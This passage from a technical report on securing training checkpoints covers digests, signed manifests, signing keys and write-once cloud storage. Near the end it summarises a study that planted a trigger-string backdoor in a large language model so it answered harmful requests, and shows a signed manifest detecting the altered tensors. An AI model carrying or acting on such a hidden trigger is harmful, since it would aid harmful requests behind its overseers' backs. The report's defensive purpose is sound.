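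Gan and Ghodsi also use lattice hashing, which adds the digests of the blocks instead of arranging them in a tree:

$$H = \sum_i h(i \,\|\, M_i) \bmod q$$

Here $M_i$ is the data in block $i$, the symbol $\|$ joins the block's number to its data, and $h$ is a hash whose output is a list of small numbers. The sum adds these lists position by position, discarding multiples of $q$. Each GPU can total its own blocks, and the job then adds the totals in any order. If the hash left out the block number, an attacker could rearrange the blocks without changing the sum.

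Sums of hashes are easier to forge than ordinary digests, and forging gets easier as the number of blocks grows. Gan and Ghodsi use a 64-byte sum. Their design follows Folly, a Facebook software library, but the standard sum in Folly is 2,048 bytes. A checkpoint with billions of blocks would need a 2,048-byte sum or a Merkle tree.

Tensor digests can also help with debugging, since a job can use them to compare data-parallel copies that should be identical. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* describes hash checks that exposed communication bugs and diverged copies, but it doesn't specify how the checks divided the data.

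Neither a file digest nor a tensor digest replaces the other, because a file digest lets the loader reject an altered file before interpreting any of it, and a tensor digest remains useful after the job has rearranged the data.

### A test with damaged checkpoints

*Crash-Consistent Checkpointing for AI Training on macOS/APFS* (Jeon, 2025) combines both kinds of digest and tests them on a Mac. The software saves the model, the optimizer state and the random-number state as separate files. It then writes a manifest with each file's SHA-256 digest, and finally a commit record with the manifest's digest. Before accepting a checkpoint, an integrity guard tries to load it, compares the digests and looks for invalid numbers. If any check fails, it falls back to the next older checkpoint.

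Jeon then damaged 1,200 saved checkpoints in three ways and left 400 intact:

| Damage | Checkpoints | Detected | Caught by the file digest | Caught by the tensor digest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped bits | 400 | 400 | 400 | 387 |
| A range overwritten with zeros | 400 | 399 | 399 | 370 |
| A file cut short | 400 | 400 | 400 | 0 (loading failed) |
| None | 400 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Jeon does not explain the one missed case. SHA-256 would practically never miss a real change, so the overwritten range most likely already contained zeros and the file stayed the same. The results for flipped bits show a weakness of tensor digests. Seven of those files failed to load, so at least six others loaded with every tensor digest unchanged. The damage was probably in parts of the file outside the tensors, and only the file digest detected it.

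Jeon also measured how much longer it takes to write checkpoints safely. A plain write took a median of 2.47 milliseconds. Forcing the files onto the disk before renaming them raised the median by 56.5%, and forcing the directory onto the disk as well brought the increase to 84.2%. In the slowest 1% of writes, the increases were at least 108% and 571%. These figures compare ways of writing to disk and don't isolate the time spent on hashing.

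In a separate test, Jeon interrupted 430 plain writes, and none left a usable checkpoint. The test provides little evidence about the safer methods, because Jeon didn't interrupt any of their writes, and every interruption came before the commit record.

The test checkpoints held about 192 KB of model and optimizer data on one machine, roughly a thirty-millionth of the example's size. More importantly, the tests only imitated accidental damage. The injected faults changed data files but never updated the digests in the manifest and commit record to match, which an attacker with access to the same directory could do. The guard also tries to load a file before it compares digests. That order is reasonable for accidental damage, but it could let malicious code run, so a guard against attackers has to check the file digest before loading.

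### Control of the root

An attacker who can replace the manifest can defeat every check in the four-shard example. After changing shard C, they calculate its new digest, 08f3, then 66be for the pair and d917 for the root, and write all three into the manifest. They store the altered shard under the name 08f3. When the job restarts, it requests 08f3, receives data that matches that digest, and computes the root listed in the manifest. The attacker's extra work is hashing one shard and two pairs of digests.

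Content addressing therefore reduces the data that must be protected from 5.67 TB to a 32-byte root. The job could send the root to a separate account where the training machines can't overwrite it, but a later reader would still need to know who put it there. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, defines an integrity claim as a statement that a model has a certain digest "as attested by identity A". A digest alone doesn't include that identity. The model-signing format from OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, adds it with one digital signature over the whole manifest.

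## Signing the checkpoint as it is written

A signature on a manifest shows who vouched for the digests in it, but it can't reveal changes made to the data before the digests were computed. Suppose an attacker alters shard C of the four-shard checkpoint while the file is on a local disk, waiting to be uploaded. If a script hashes the files in the bucket after the upload and signs the result, it signs the altered root, d917, and every later check passes. If the training process had signed the digests before the data left its memory, the signed root would have been 4ac5, and the altered shard would have failed the check at the next resume.

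The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends signing as early as possible, at the end of training rather than at publication, because a malicious or compromised insider could tamper with the model in between. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a Google white paper by Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), similarly distinguishes a model's trainer from its publisher, and notes that the trainer may not trust the publisher or the company's own storage. During a run, the rank that holds the weights corresponds to the trainer, and the software that carries them to storage corresponds to the publisher.

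### Where to compute the digest

Signing a 32-byte digest takes very little time, so the main decision is when to hash the data. The save path offers four places:

| Where the software hashes the data | Changes it would reveal | Changes it would miss | Cost in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU memory, during the pause | Any change after the hash, including in the host buffer | Changes in GPU memory before the hash | Probably milliseconds of GPU time, some GPU memory, special software |
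| Host buffer, right after the copy | Later changes in the buffer, the writer, local files and storage | Also changes during the copy to host memory | About 0.2 seconds on each of eight CPU threads per machine |
| Background writer, as it writes | Later changes in local files and storage | Also changes in the waiting buffer or by the writer itself | The same CPU time, with no longer pause |
| Storage, after the upload | Later changes in storage | All changes before or during the upload | Reading back 5.67 TB |

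The GPU times are estimates. Gan and Ghodsi needed up to 26 seconds to hash their largest model on a CPU, and the GPU was 269 times as fast with a Merkle tree based on SHA-3. If both figures refer to the same hash function, the GPU took about a tenth of a second to hash the 8.6 GB model and would take around 4 milliseconds for a 346 MB shard. Training has to wait during the hashing.

Hashing on the GPU covers only the tensors, because the checkpoint files don't exist yet. It leaves out everything the CPU adds later, such as file headers, PyTorch's `.metadata` and the position in the training data. Jobs that use NVIDIA's GPUDirect Storage move data directly between GPU memory and storage, so they have no host buffer to hash, and hashing on the GPU is their only early option.

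Gan and Ghodsi also copy the private key into GPU memory and sign there, which took 8.94 milliseconds for a single digest. An ordinary save doesn't need this step, because the GPU can return the digest to the CPU for signing, so the key can't leak from GPU memory. Their design assumes that the signing machine is secure, so it doesn't address an intruder who changes the weights before they are hashed.

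Hashing 346 MB in the host buffer at 2 GB/s takes 0.17 seconds. If training waited for the hash, the 0.59-second pause that *ByteCheckpoint* reported would grow by about 30%. The software could hash in the background instead, but the data in the buffer could then be altered before it was hashed.

The background writer already reads every byte, so it can hash the data with little extra work, but an intruder who controls the writer can store false weights with a matching digest. The writer's digest also can't reveal changes made to the buffer while it waits to be written, which can take minutes.

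Hashing after the upload is still useful as a second check. A program can read a shard back and compare its hash with the digest the rank signed earlier, which would reveal a faulty upload while other copies still exist.

A team that doesn't want to write GPU code can combine two of these places. The training process hashes the tensors in the host buffer before the pause ends, and the writer adds a digest for each file. On a resume, the loader checks the file digests before opening anything and the tensor digests before training starts. A compromised writer could produce a matching file digest for a false shard, but the tensor digest would expose the changed weights. (The files should use a tensor-only format, or the false shard could run code before the loader reached the second check.)

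### From 16,384 shards to one manifest

The ranks finish at different times, and any of them can fail, so one process has to decide when the checkpoint is complete. A save with signatures could work as follows:

1. During the pause, each rank copies its shard to host memory and hashes it. It signs a short record containing the run, the step, its rank number and the digest, under an identity that the cluster issued for this job.
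2. The rank sends the record directly to a coordinator, without going through the writer, and continues training. The writer stores the shard and reports when it has finished.
3. The coordinator waits for a signed record and a success report from every rank. It checks the signatures, confirms that each signer was entitled to its rank number, and rejects records for a different run or step.
4. The coordinator lists all the shards and small files in one manifest, signs it, and stores the manifest and signature with the checkpoint.
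5. The coordinator writes the commit marker and then updates the latest pointer.

The coordinator has to write the commit marker after the signature. If it wrote the marker first, a crash could leave a checkpoint that looked complete but had no signature. The loader would then have to accept unsigned checkpoints, and an attacker could get a false one loaded by deleting its signature. With the marker written last, the loader can reject every unsigned checkpoint, and a crash during signing loses only one save.

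One signature over the whole manifest also covers the shards as a single set. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that signing a model's files separately could let them get out of sync and would complicate verification.

The ranks' own signatures are useful because a cluster's internal network often doesn't authenticate messages. Without them, an intruder on one machine might send the coordinator a false digest in another rank's name. If the coordinator keeps these signatures in the checkpoint, a restarting job can also detect whether the coordinator replaced a digest. At a common size of 64 bytes, 16,384 signatures take about 1 MB, plus the certificates needed to check them. A processor core can check thousands of signatures per second, so the coordinator would need seconds at most, while training continued.

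A compromised rank could block every checkpoint by withholding its record, just as a broken rank already can by failing to write its shard. Operators therefore need an alarm that goes off after several unsigned saves in a row. Otherwise the run could continue for hours with no recent checkpoint to load.

### What the signature should cover

A manifest with only file names and digests shows that the files belong together, but an attacker could still present them as something else. The signed part should therefore also identify the checkpoint:

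| Signed field | What it helps prevent |
|---|---|
| Run | Loading a checkpoint from another run under the same account |
| Step | Passing off an early checkpoint as a later one |
| Number of ranks | Accepting a manifest that lists too few shards |
| Digests, with file names, tensor names and rank numbers | Changing shards or swapping them |
| Digest of the previous manifest | Adding a false checkpoint to the run's history or removing a real one |
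| Code and configuration version | Resuming with different code or settings without noticing |
| Time | Confusing the order of events, or accepting a signature made outside a certificate's validity |

The digest of the previous manifest links the checkpoints into a chain. C2PA, an industry group that develops standards for recording the origin of digital files, suggests a similar approach in its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*. Developers would treat each intermediate checkpoint as a separate item whose record names the previous checkpoint and the training dataset. If investigators find an altered checkpoint, they can use the chain to identify every checkpoint that descends from it.

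The chain branches when a run goes back to an older checkpoint. Suppose a job saves at steps 1,000, 1,100 and 1,200, and the operators then find a problem and resume from step 1,000. When the job reaches step 1,100 again, the new manifest should list the manifest from step 1,000 as its predecessor. The run now has two validly signed checkpoints for step 1,100, so the step number alone can't identify either of them.

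The reported code version doesn't prove which code ran, because an altered copy of PyTorch can still report its usual version number. A digest of the container image, the package of software from which the job started, is better evidence, though it can't show changes made to the software while it was running. A rank's clock can also be wrong, so the time should come from a separate service.

None of these fields shows whether a newer checkpoint exists, so an attacker could present an old, validly signed checkpoint as the newest. Preventing this rollback attack requires a separate check when the run resumes.

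### Keys and intruders

An intruder who controls a machine can change the weights in its GPU memory and let the machine sign the result. No arrangement of keys prevents this, but the arrangement determines whether the intruder can also sign the shards of the other 2,047 machines, the manifest, and checkpoints from other runs.

The simplest arrangement puts the same long-lived private key on every machine. An intruder who copies it from any of the 2,048 machines can use a computer outside the cluster to sign any shard or manifest for any run that uses the key. The intruder can keep doing this until the team notices and replaces the key. If the team can't tell when the theft happened, it may also have to distrust older checkpoints. Giving each machine its own key would limit an intruder who stole one key to that machine's shards, but the team would have to manage 2,048 keys. Chaudhuri and colleagues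 note that Hugging Face lets developers sign models with long-lived GPG keys and that few do, probably because managing the keys takes effort and signing slows the upload.

Short-lived certificates avoid most of that work. The training process creates a temporary key pair and proves its identity to a certificate authority, a service that issues signed statements about who holds a key. The authority returns a certificate that expires after, say, an hour. A stolen key becomes useless once the certificate expires, but an intruder who still controls the machine can request a new certificate.

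The name on a certificate matters as much as its lifetime. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe Google's plan to tie each model to the service account that trained it, so that an insider can't overwrite the model undetected. But if all 2,048 machines share one service account, an intruder on any of them can sign the manifest and every other machine's shards. The cluster should issue each certificate to an individual machine or rank, and the loader should accept only manifests signed by the coordinator.

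With a separate signing service, the private key never reaches the training machines, which log in to the service and send it digests to sign. An intruder on one machine can't copy the key and can get only the signatures the service grants to that machine. The service could refuse to sign digests for another machine's ranks, or a manifest that lacks records from some ranks. It could also act as the coordinator. However, it receives only digests, so it can't check whether the weights behind them are correct. An attacker who took over the service could sign anything, and the job couldn't complete any checkpoints during an outage of the service.

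Hardware security modules and similar devices can stop an intruder from copying a key, but not from using a compromised machine to request signatures.

For the example run, short-lived certificates for the ranks would work well with a signing service for the manifest. An intruder on one machine could then falsify eight shards, or about 0.05% of the checkpoint. That might still be enough for a backdoor, since the Lazarus attack changes fewer than one in a million weights in a model of this size. But the intruder would need to control a machine that holds the right layer.

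### OpenSSF Model Signing and Sigstore

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes an existing signature format that developers can use with any type of model file. The signed manifest and any optional annotations go in a separate file, so signing doesn't change the model's files. Signers can use a plain key, a self-signed certificate, a certificate from a company's certificate authority, or Sigstore. Red Hat warns that many organizations' security policies discourage self-signed certificates. According to the Coalition for Secure AI, NVIDIA has used the format for every model it has published in its NGC catalog since March 2025.

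Sigstore is an open-source project that combines short-lived certificates with a record of every signature. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how a training job can sign a model this way. The job presents a token that proves its identity and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. It then stores the signature and certificate in a transparency log, a database where entries can be added but not changed. Users can verify the model even after the certificate expires. A company that monitors the log can also discover signatures it didn't authorize, such as one from an insider who tried to release a model in its name.

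When OpenSSF released the first stable version of its signing library in 2025, Google advised developers to sign models during training and verify them before every use, including in another training run. OpenSSF gives the same advice. Google's guarantee holds only if nobody has compromised the training infrastructure, so it covers a tampered file in a storage bucket but not an intruder on a training machine.

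The advice focuses on models that pass from one team to another, but resuming a job after a failure raises the same problem. Chaudhuri and colleagues had already addressed it in 2024. For long jobs on shared machines, they preferred to sign all the checkpoints so that attackers couldn't force an interrupted job to load a corrupted one. Their library left this option off by default because signing huge checkpoints could add delays, and they were looking for ways to sign in parallel. Most of that delay comes from hashing, which a training job can spread over all its machines.

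### Signing every few minutes

The library needs additions before it can handle a run that saves every four minutes. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the guide to an October 2025 version, explains that the software hashes files and parts of files but doesn't yet support tensors. In ordinary use, it therefore signs a checkpoint only after the writer has created the files. Because the library separates hashing from signing, a coordinator could in principle give it the digests that the ranks had already signed, so no single machine would have to read all 5.67 TB.

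The format also needs a place for the run, step and other identifying fields. Maruseac and colleagues describe custom annotations as a future feature. Until the library supports them, the coordinator can put the fields and the ranks' signatures in a small file and list that file in the manifest, so the final signature covers them.

The schedule for issuing certificates has to suit how often the run saves. Saving every four minutes produces 360 checkpoints a day. If each of the 16,384 ranks requested a new certificate for every save, the certificate authority would have to issue 5.9 million a day. With one certificate per machine per hour, it would issue about 49,000 a day. The library's automatic signing supports identities from Google Cloud and from GitHub Actions, GitLab and Buildkite, which are services for building and testing software. A company that trains on its own cluster would need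 its own certificate authority or a private installation of Sigstore.

Sigstore envisions developers calling their usual save function and the signing happening automatically. In an asynchronous save, that function would have to hash the data before the training pause ends but delay the final signature until all ranks have finished. If the signing service is down, training can continue, but the job shouldn't mark any checkpoint as complete until the service has signed its manifest.

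### Public logs and private runs

Sigstore's documentation describes its log as permanent and its signatures as publicly auditable. This is an advantage for a released model because anyone can check that they have the same version as everyone else. Google notes that an attacker therefore can't show different versions to different users.

Recording each checkpoint's signature in a public log could reveal too much about a private training run. A run that saved every four minutes for 54 days would add 19,440 entries. They wouldn't contain the weights, but each could show which account signed and when. A competitor could use them to work out when the run started, how often it saved and when it stopped for repairs. The company couldn't delete the entries later.

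A private installation of Sigstore keeps this information inside the company, but outsiders no longer hold a copy of the log. An administrator who controlled both the log and the storage could rewrite both so that they match. The company can reduce this risk by putting a different team in charge of the log and giving an outside party a daily digest of the entire log. The digest reveals almost nothing about the run, but any later change to the entries it covers would produce a different digest. If the company releases the final model, it could still use the public log for that model.

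### A signed manifest against a real attack

In *BADENGRAM*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in a full-size production model and then tested a signed manifest on it. The model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, has 176 billion parameters, including a large table of learned values that it looks up for particular sequences of text. A small additional set of weights controls how those values enter the rest of the computation.

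The researchers trained six tensors from this set and left the table and all other weights unchanged. The six contain 32.8 million parameters, or 0.019% of the model. The attack made the model comply with harmful requests when the prompt contained a meaningless trigger string. On 115 requests from HarmBench, a test of whether models refuse such requests, the altered model gave harmful answers 47.8% of the time with the trigger and 0.9% without it. On 50 requests from a similar test, AdvBench, the rates for a separately trained version were 64% with the trigger and zero without it. That version answered 84 of 100 ordinary factual questions correctly, compared with 87 for the original, a difference that could be due to chance.

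In the defense, the model's producer signs a manifest that ties an approved version to the digest of every shard. Before loading the model, a verifier checks the signature, recomputes the digests, and rejects the checkpoint if any file is missing, added or changed. The verifier accepted the original checkpoint and rejected the altered one, flagging exactly the six tensors that the attack had changed. Checking only the large table would have missed these changes.

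The result shows that the method works on a model of this size and can locate the damage. It is weaker evidence about speed, because the researchers don't report how long verification took, and a released model has no optimizer state or frequent saves. The detection itself is expected, since a cryptographic hash should catch a backdoor however subtle it is.

Fogel and colleagues list three situations in which the verifier would fail. In one, the producer signs a model that is already malicious, so the signature is valid. Similarly, in the 2020 attack on the software company SolarWinds, the intruders inserted their code before the company signed its updates. Better protection of the signing keys wouldn't have stopped them, although the Coalition for Secure AI cites the attack as an example of leaked keys. In a training run, the equivalent is an intruder who changes the weights in GPU memory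 before the rank hashes them.

The verifier also fails if the attacker controls the signing system. In one route the researchers describe, an attacker rewrites and re-signs the shards, for example through a compromised model registry or a malicious mirror site. If the attacker signs with a different key, the loader can still reject the checkpoint by checking the signer's identity, which the Coalition for Secure AI recommends doing before checking the files. That check does not stop an attacker who has stolen the producer's key.

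Finally, the verifier can't detect a change made after it has finished, such as an edit to the model in memory.

A signature also can't repair a checkpoint. If an attacker with write access alters or deletes every stored copy, the loader can reject the altered ones, but the run has no valid checkpoint to resume from.

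## Storage that refuses overwriting and deletion

Write-once storage prevents anyone from overwriting or deleting a stored version until a set date. It can keep a good checkpoint available even when an attacker has write access, which a signature can't do. The large cloud providers market it mostly for financial and medical records that firms must keep under regulations, but it works the same way for checkpoints.

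### What stolen keys can do to an unlocked bucket

*Abusing AWS Native Services* (2025), a report by the security company Halcyon, describes attacks on two S3 customers in a ransomware campaign. The attackers used leaked or stolen access keys that could read and write objects. They rewrote the victims' data with SSE-C, an S3 option in which the customer supplies the encryption key with each request. S3 uses that key without storing it, so only the attackers could decrypt the result. They also scheduled the files for deletion within seven days and left ransom notes.

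AWS's *Preventing unintended encryption of Amazon S3 objects* (2025) reports that attackers with valid credentials ran large numbers of copy operations that overwrote objects with re-encrypted versions. They didn't exploit any flaw in S3. Amazon blocked many attempts automatically, but malicious requests are hard to distinguish from legitimate ones when the credentials are valid.

In April 2026, Amazon began turning SSE-C off by default for new buckets, and for existing buckets in accounts that had no SSE-C-encrypted data (AWS, *Amazon S3 starts rolling out new security best practice*, 2026). That removes a convenient method, but someone with the same keys could still download an object, encrypt it on another computer and upload it under the old name. They could also upload a shard with a few changed weights. Neither report on the campaign mentions checkpoints, but a training job that saves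 to S3 and resumes from it needs the same read and write permissions.

### Who can end a lock early on S3

S3's write-once feature, Object Lock, requires S3 to keep each stored version of an object until the date set for that version. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes two modes, governance and compliance.

In governance mode, anyone with the `s3:BypassGovernanceRetention` permission can delete a locked version or shorten its retention period. The request must explicitly include the bypass, but Amazon's web console includes it by default. An administrator with the permission could therefore delete a locked checkpoint by accident when using the console.

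In compliance mode, not even the root user, the login with full control of the account, can delete a locked version or shorten its retention. The only way around the lock is to close the account, which can be done by the root user or by an administrator of the larger organization that a company's accounts usually belong to. According to AWS, the owner then has 90 days to reopen the account before Amazon deletes its contents, and must pay any outstanding balance within 30 days. Nobody can read the checkpoints while the account is closed, so closing it would stop a run from resuming well before it destroyed any data.

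A legal hold protects a version until someone with the required permission removes the hold. It works independently of both modes, so a user who can bypass governance mode still can't delete a version under a legal hold. AWS suggests that one team manage the holds and another manage the storage.

AWS's *Amazon S3 Object Lock now supports variable retention with event holds* (2026) announced another option in September, the event hold, which protects a version until someone releases the hold and then for a fixed period afterward. In compliance mode, an intruder who can release holds can start that period but can't shorten it, so a seven-day period would give the team a week to notice. AWS's *Flexibly control Amazon S3 Object Lock retention based on real business events* describes how to split the permissions for releasing holds and deleting versions so that no single account has both.

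Locking checkpoints in a bucket doesn't protect the key that encrypts them. If someone deletes that key, the checkpoints may become unreadable, according to AWS's *Object Lock considerations*.

### Who can end a lock early on Google Cloud and Azure

Google Cloud Storage lets customers set a retention policy for a whole bucket, which also covers objects already in it. Anyone who can change the bucket's settings can shorten or remove the policy until someone locks it with Bucket Lock. According to Google Cloud, nobody can shorten or remove a locked policy, but it can still be lengthened. Locking also places a lien on the project that contains the bucket. The lien blocks deletion of the project, but a project owner can remove the lien and then delete the project.

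Google also offers retention for individual objects. Its two modes, Unlocked and Locked, correspond to governance and compliance mode on S3. Google protects encryption keys better than S3 does, because Google Cloud doesn't let anyone destroy a key in its key service while that key encrypts locked objects. But the lock doesn't cover an object's editable metadata, so that metadata is a poor place to store digests.

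On Azure, Microsoft's cloud, a retention policy also starts unlocked, and Microsoft recommends locking it within about 24 hours. Once it is locked, nobody, not even an administrator, can delete the policy or shorten the retention period. Customers can extend the locked policy on a container (Azure's equivalent of a bucket) up to five times. If a customer stops paying, the contract determines how long Microsoft keeps the data. Azure also has legal holds, which last until someone clears them.

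Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about whether unlocked policies prevent deletion. Its overview of immutable storage says they do, but *Container-level write once, read many (WORM) policies for immutable blob data* says they provide no delete protection. The difference matters little in practice, because anyone who can remove the policy can then delete the data.

An owner on AWS could get around a lock by deleting the account. This doesn't work on Azure, which won't delete a storage account while a container with a locked policy still holds data.

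### Locked versions and unlocked names

It is easy to assume that a locked object's name is locked too. On S3, the lock protects only a version. S3 gives every upload in such a bucket a version identifier, and a program that asks for an object by name gets the latest version. Suppose a job saves a shard and an attacker then tries to replace and delete it:

| Request | What S3 does | What a reader gets by name |
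|---|---|---|
| The job uploads the shard | Stores and locks version 1 | Version 1 |
| The attacker uploads a false shard under the same name | Stores version 2 | Version 2, the false shard |
| The attacker deletes the name | Reports success and adds a delete marker | Nothing |
| The attacker tries to delete version 1 | Denies access | Nothing |

Version 1 stays intact, but after the second request, a job that reads by name never gets it. This confuses customers often enough that Dell, whose storage systems follow the same rules, has a support article about locked objects that seem to have disappeared. Dell points out that the new version is locked too. If the bucket locks every upload for seven days in compliance mode, nobody can remove the false shard during that week.

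Delete markers and later uploads don't affect a loader that reads each shard by its version identifier. When S3 stores a shard, it returns the identifier to the writer, which sends it to the coordinator. The coordinator records it in the manifest next to the shard's digest and then signs the manifest. On a resume, the loader requests that exact version. A compromised writer could report the wrong identifier, but the data would then fail the digest check. The manifest can't contain its own version identifier, so the job must store that elsewhere, for example in the pointer to the latest checkpoint.

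Conditional writes can stop the false upload itself. AWS's *How to prevent object overwrites with conditional writes* describes a header, `If-None-Match`, that makes S3 reject an upload if the name is already in use. If two programs try to upload an object under the same name at once, the first to finish succeeds and the other gets an error.

An attacker could leave out the header, so the bucket's owner has to require it in the bucket policy. According to AWS's *Enforce conditional writes on Amazon S3 buckets*, such a policy also blocks copy operations into the bucket. It would therefore have stopped the method Amazon saw in the 2025 campaign, as long as the attacker couldn't use the stolen keys to change the policy.

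Conditional writes don't block an upload when the object's current version is a delete marker, because S3 then treats the name as free. An attacker with permission to delete could add a marker and then upload a false shard, so the writer's account should not have that permission.

Refusing overwrites can also interrupt saves. An attacker who can guess the names of the next checkpoint's files could upload junk under them first, and the job's own uploads would fail. A random string in the checkpoint's path makes the names hard to guess. A network fault can also interrupt a save if the reply to a successful upload gets lost, because S3 will reject the retry. The software should then check whether the stored object has the right digest.

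On Google Cloud Storage, an upload can't replace a retained object if versioning is off, but if versioning is on, a new upload can take over the object's name, as on S3. Google calls its numbered versions generations, and it accepts an upload with the condition "generation 0" only if the name has no live version. Google Cloud's *IAM permissions for Cloud Storage* explains that replacing an object requires permission both to create and to delete, so an account that can only create objects can't overwrite any. On S3, by contrast, permission to upload includes permission to overwrite.

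On Azure, a policy for a whole container blocks overwriting even after the retention period ends. Azure also supports policies for individual versions, under which an overwrite creates a new version, according to Microsoft's *Version-level write once, read many (WORM) policies for immutable blob data*. This means readers again need the version identifier to retrieve the original.

| Lock | Who can end it early | An upload under the same name |
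|---|---|---|
| S3, governance mode | Users with the bypass permission | Becomes the current version |
| S3, compliance mode | Nobody, except by closing the account | Becomes the current version |
| S3, legal hold | Users who can remove holds | Becomes the current version |
| Google, unlocked bucket policy | Users who can change the bucket's settings | Fails, unless versioning is on |
| Google, locked bucket policy | Nobody, except by removing the lien and deleting the project | Fails, unless versioning is on |
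| Azure, unlocked container policy | Users who can change the policy | Fails |
| Azure, locked container policy | Nobody | Fails |
| Azure, locked version policy | Nobody | Becomes the current version |
| Azure, legal hold | Users who can clear the hold | Fails for a container hold, becomes the current version for a version hold |

### Setting up the bucket

On S3, a team could set up the storage as follows:

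1. Create a separate account for the bucket, with administrators who don't run the training cluster. Limit who can close accounts in the wider organization.
2. Turn on Object Lock with a default retention of seven days, so that S3 locks every version on arrival. Test it in governance mode, then switch to compliance mode.
3. Give the training job a writer account that can create objects but can't delete them, change their retention or edit the bucket's settings. Require conditional writes.
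4. Give resuming jobs a separate reader account that can fetch specific versions but can't write.
5. Send the logs to another account.
6. Using each account in turn, try to overwrite a test checkpoint, delete it and shorten its retention.

The writer and reader should both use temporary credentials. AWS says stolen long-term access keys were the root cause of the 2025 campaign and of many other security incidents.

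An upload can override the default retention in step 2 by specifying its own lock settings, so AWS calls the default "not an enforcement control". Setting retention takes a separate permission, and withholding it from the writer prevents the override. A resource control policy, which applies across an organization, can impose the same limit on the account's own administrators. Azure similarly lets someone upload a version with a custom policy even if the container's default policy is locked, and the custom policy stays unlocked until someone locks it.

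Retention periods can also be too long. S3 allows up to 100 years, so an intruder with permission to set retention could lock worthless data in compliance mode and leave the company paying to store it. AWS describes a bucket policy that caps the period. An event hold can still keep data locked past the cap, because S3 keeps moving the retention end date forward until someone releases the hold. The policy should therefore also restrict who can place holds.

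S3 can't deliver its server access logs to a bucket with Object Lock, so the logs need a separate bucket. CloudTrail, Amazon's service for recording account activity, can keep delivering records after someone closes the account, unless they delete the CloudTrail configuration first. Useful alarms would flag a second version under an existing name, a delete marker on a recent checkpoint, and any change to the bucket's policy or cleanup rules.

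### What retention costs

Microsoft doesn't charge extra for storing immutable data, and Amazon doesn't charge extra for event holds. The cost comes from keeping data that nobody can delete. If a checkpoint has size $S$ and the run saves every $t$ hours, a retention of $R$ hours keeps this much data locked:

$$V = \frac{S\,R}{t}$$

Saving every 30 minutes produces 48 checkpoints a day. At 5.67 TB each, that is 272 TB a day, or 1.9 PB over seven days. At an assumed $20 per terabyte per month, storage costs about $38,000 a month. At an assumed $2 per hour each, 16,384 GPUs cost $23.6 million a month, so the locked storage adds less than 0.2% to that. Saving every four minutes would raise the volume to 14.3 PB and the storage bill to about $286,000 a month, or 1.2% of the cost of the GPUs.

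Moving checkpoints to a cheaper storage class may not save money. AWS's *Amazon S3 removes 30-day minimum for transitions to S3 Standard-IA* (2026) announced that customers can move objects on the day they create them to storage classes that cost up to 40% less. But Amazon has traditionally billed for at least 30 days of storage per object in these classes. If it still does, a checkpoint that the team keeps for seven days would cost about two and a half times as much there as in standard storage.

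### Locking only some checkpoints

A team could reduce the locked volume from 1.9 PB to 238 TB by locking only every eighth checkpoint, or one every four hours. But if an attacker destroyed all the unlocked checkpoints just before the next locked save, the run could lose four hours of work instead of half an hour. The extra 3.5 hours come to about 57,000 GPU-hours, or $115,000 at the assumed price.

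Locking fewer checkpoints would save at most $33,000 a month, or $60,000 over a 54-day run like Llama 3's. Locking all of them would therefore pay for itself only if the chance of such an attack during the run were at least about one in two. A team might still prefer to lock everything to avoid the delay, but locking only some checkpoints often seems reasonable.

This calculation holds only if the job rejects altered checkpoints when it resumes. Otherwise, an attacker can change the newest unlocked checkpoint and wait for a failure, and the job can then load it even though other checkpoints are locked.

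A week may also be too short. In the ByteDance case, the former colleagues alleged that the sabotage went on for months before anyone found the cause. A team can cover a whole run with less storage by keeping fewer checkpoints as they age. If it kept every checkpoint for one day, one every four hours for a week, and one a day until the end of a 54-day run, the locked volume would peak at about 740 TB, less than half of what it would need to keep every checkpoint for seven days.

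S3 can support this schedule because users with permission to set retention can extend a lock. The bucket could lock every new checkpoint for one day, and a separate service could then extend the locks on the chosen ones. In compliance mode, an intruder who took over that service could lengthen locks but not shorten them. The service has to act within the first day, so the team needs an alarm that goes off if it fails.

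### Temporary files and cleanup

Training software often relies on being able to delete what it writes. On an object store, renaming a finished checkpoint means copying it and then deleting the original. A locked bucket keeps the original, so each save takes up 11.3 TB instead of 5.67 TB. If the bucket requires conditional writes, the copy fails. Azure also blocks renaming locked files in accounts that organize data in directories. Software that uses a commit marker instead of a rename avoids these problems.

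Pointers to the latest checkpoint have a similar problem because they change with every save. The job can create a new pointer each time, with the step number in its name, or keep the pointer in a different store with its own protection.

Many programs keep the last few checkpoints and delete the rest. In a locked bucket, the team should turn off this automatic deletion and use a lifecycle rule instead, which makes the storage service delete objects after a set time. Lifecycle rules can't delete locked versions, but on S3 they can add delete markers that hide them. The training job therefore shouldn't have permission to edit the rules.

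On S3, the parts of a large upload don't become an object until the upload finishes, so a bucket policy that requires conditional writes has to exempt the parts and apply the condition at the end. AWS recommends a lifecycle rule to remove the parts of abandoned uploads, which otherwise add to the bill. In Google's parallel composite uploads, each piece is itself an object, so Google advises against them in buckets with a retention policy, where the pieces would stay until their retention ended.

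An interrupted save also leaves locked shards behind. If the bucket prevents overwriting, the job can't reuse their names, so each attempt should have its own path.

### Parallel file systems

Lustre, an open-source parallel file system that many supercomputers use, has no equivalent of compliance mode. It relies on ordinary file permissions, which an administrator can change. Linux also has an "immutable" flag that blocks changes to a file, but root can remove it.

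Without further restrictions, an intruder with root access on any training machine could alter every checkpoint. A setting called root squash treats root on those machines as an ordinary user, but root can still switch to the training job's account and change any file the job can change. To limit this, a process on a separate server could copy each finished checkpoint to a directory that the training machines can only read.

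Snapshots are the nearest substitute for a lock. A snapshot is a read-only record of the file system at one moment, and Lustre supports snapshots when its servers store their data on ZFS. Someone who controls a training machine can't change a snapshot, but a storage administrator can delete it. Snapshots also miss any version of a file that is replaced before the next snapshot. If the system takes one every hour and an attacker alters a checkpoint ten minutes after it is saved, the next snapshot may contain only the altered version.

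Snapshots also take up space for old checkpoints, because deleting a checkpoint doesn't free its space while a snapshot still refers to it. Saving a checkpoint every 30 minutes and keeping frequent snapshots for a week would take up about the same 1.9 PB.

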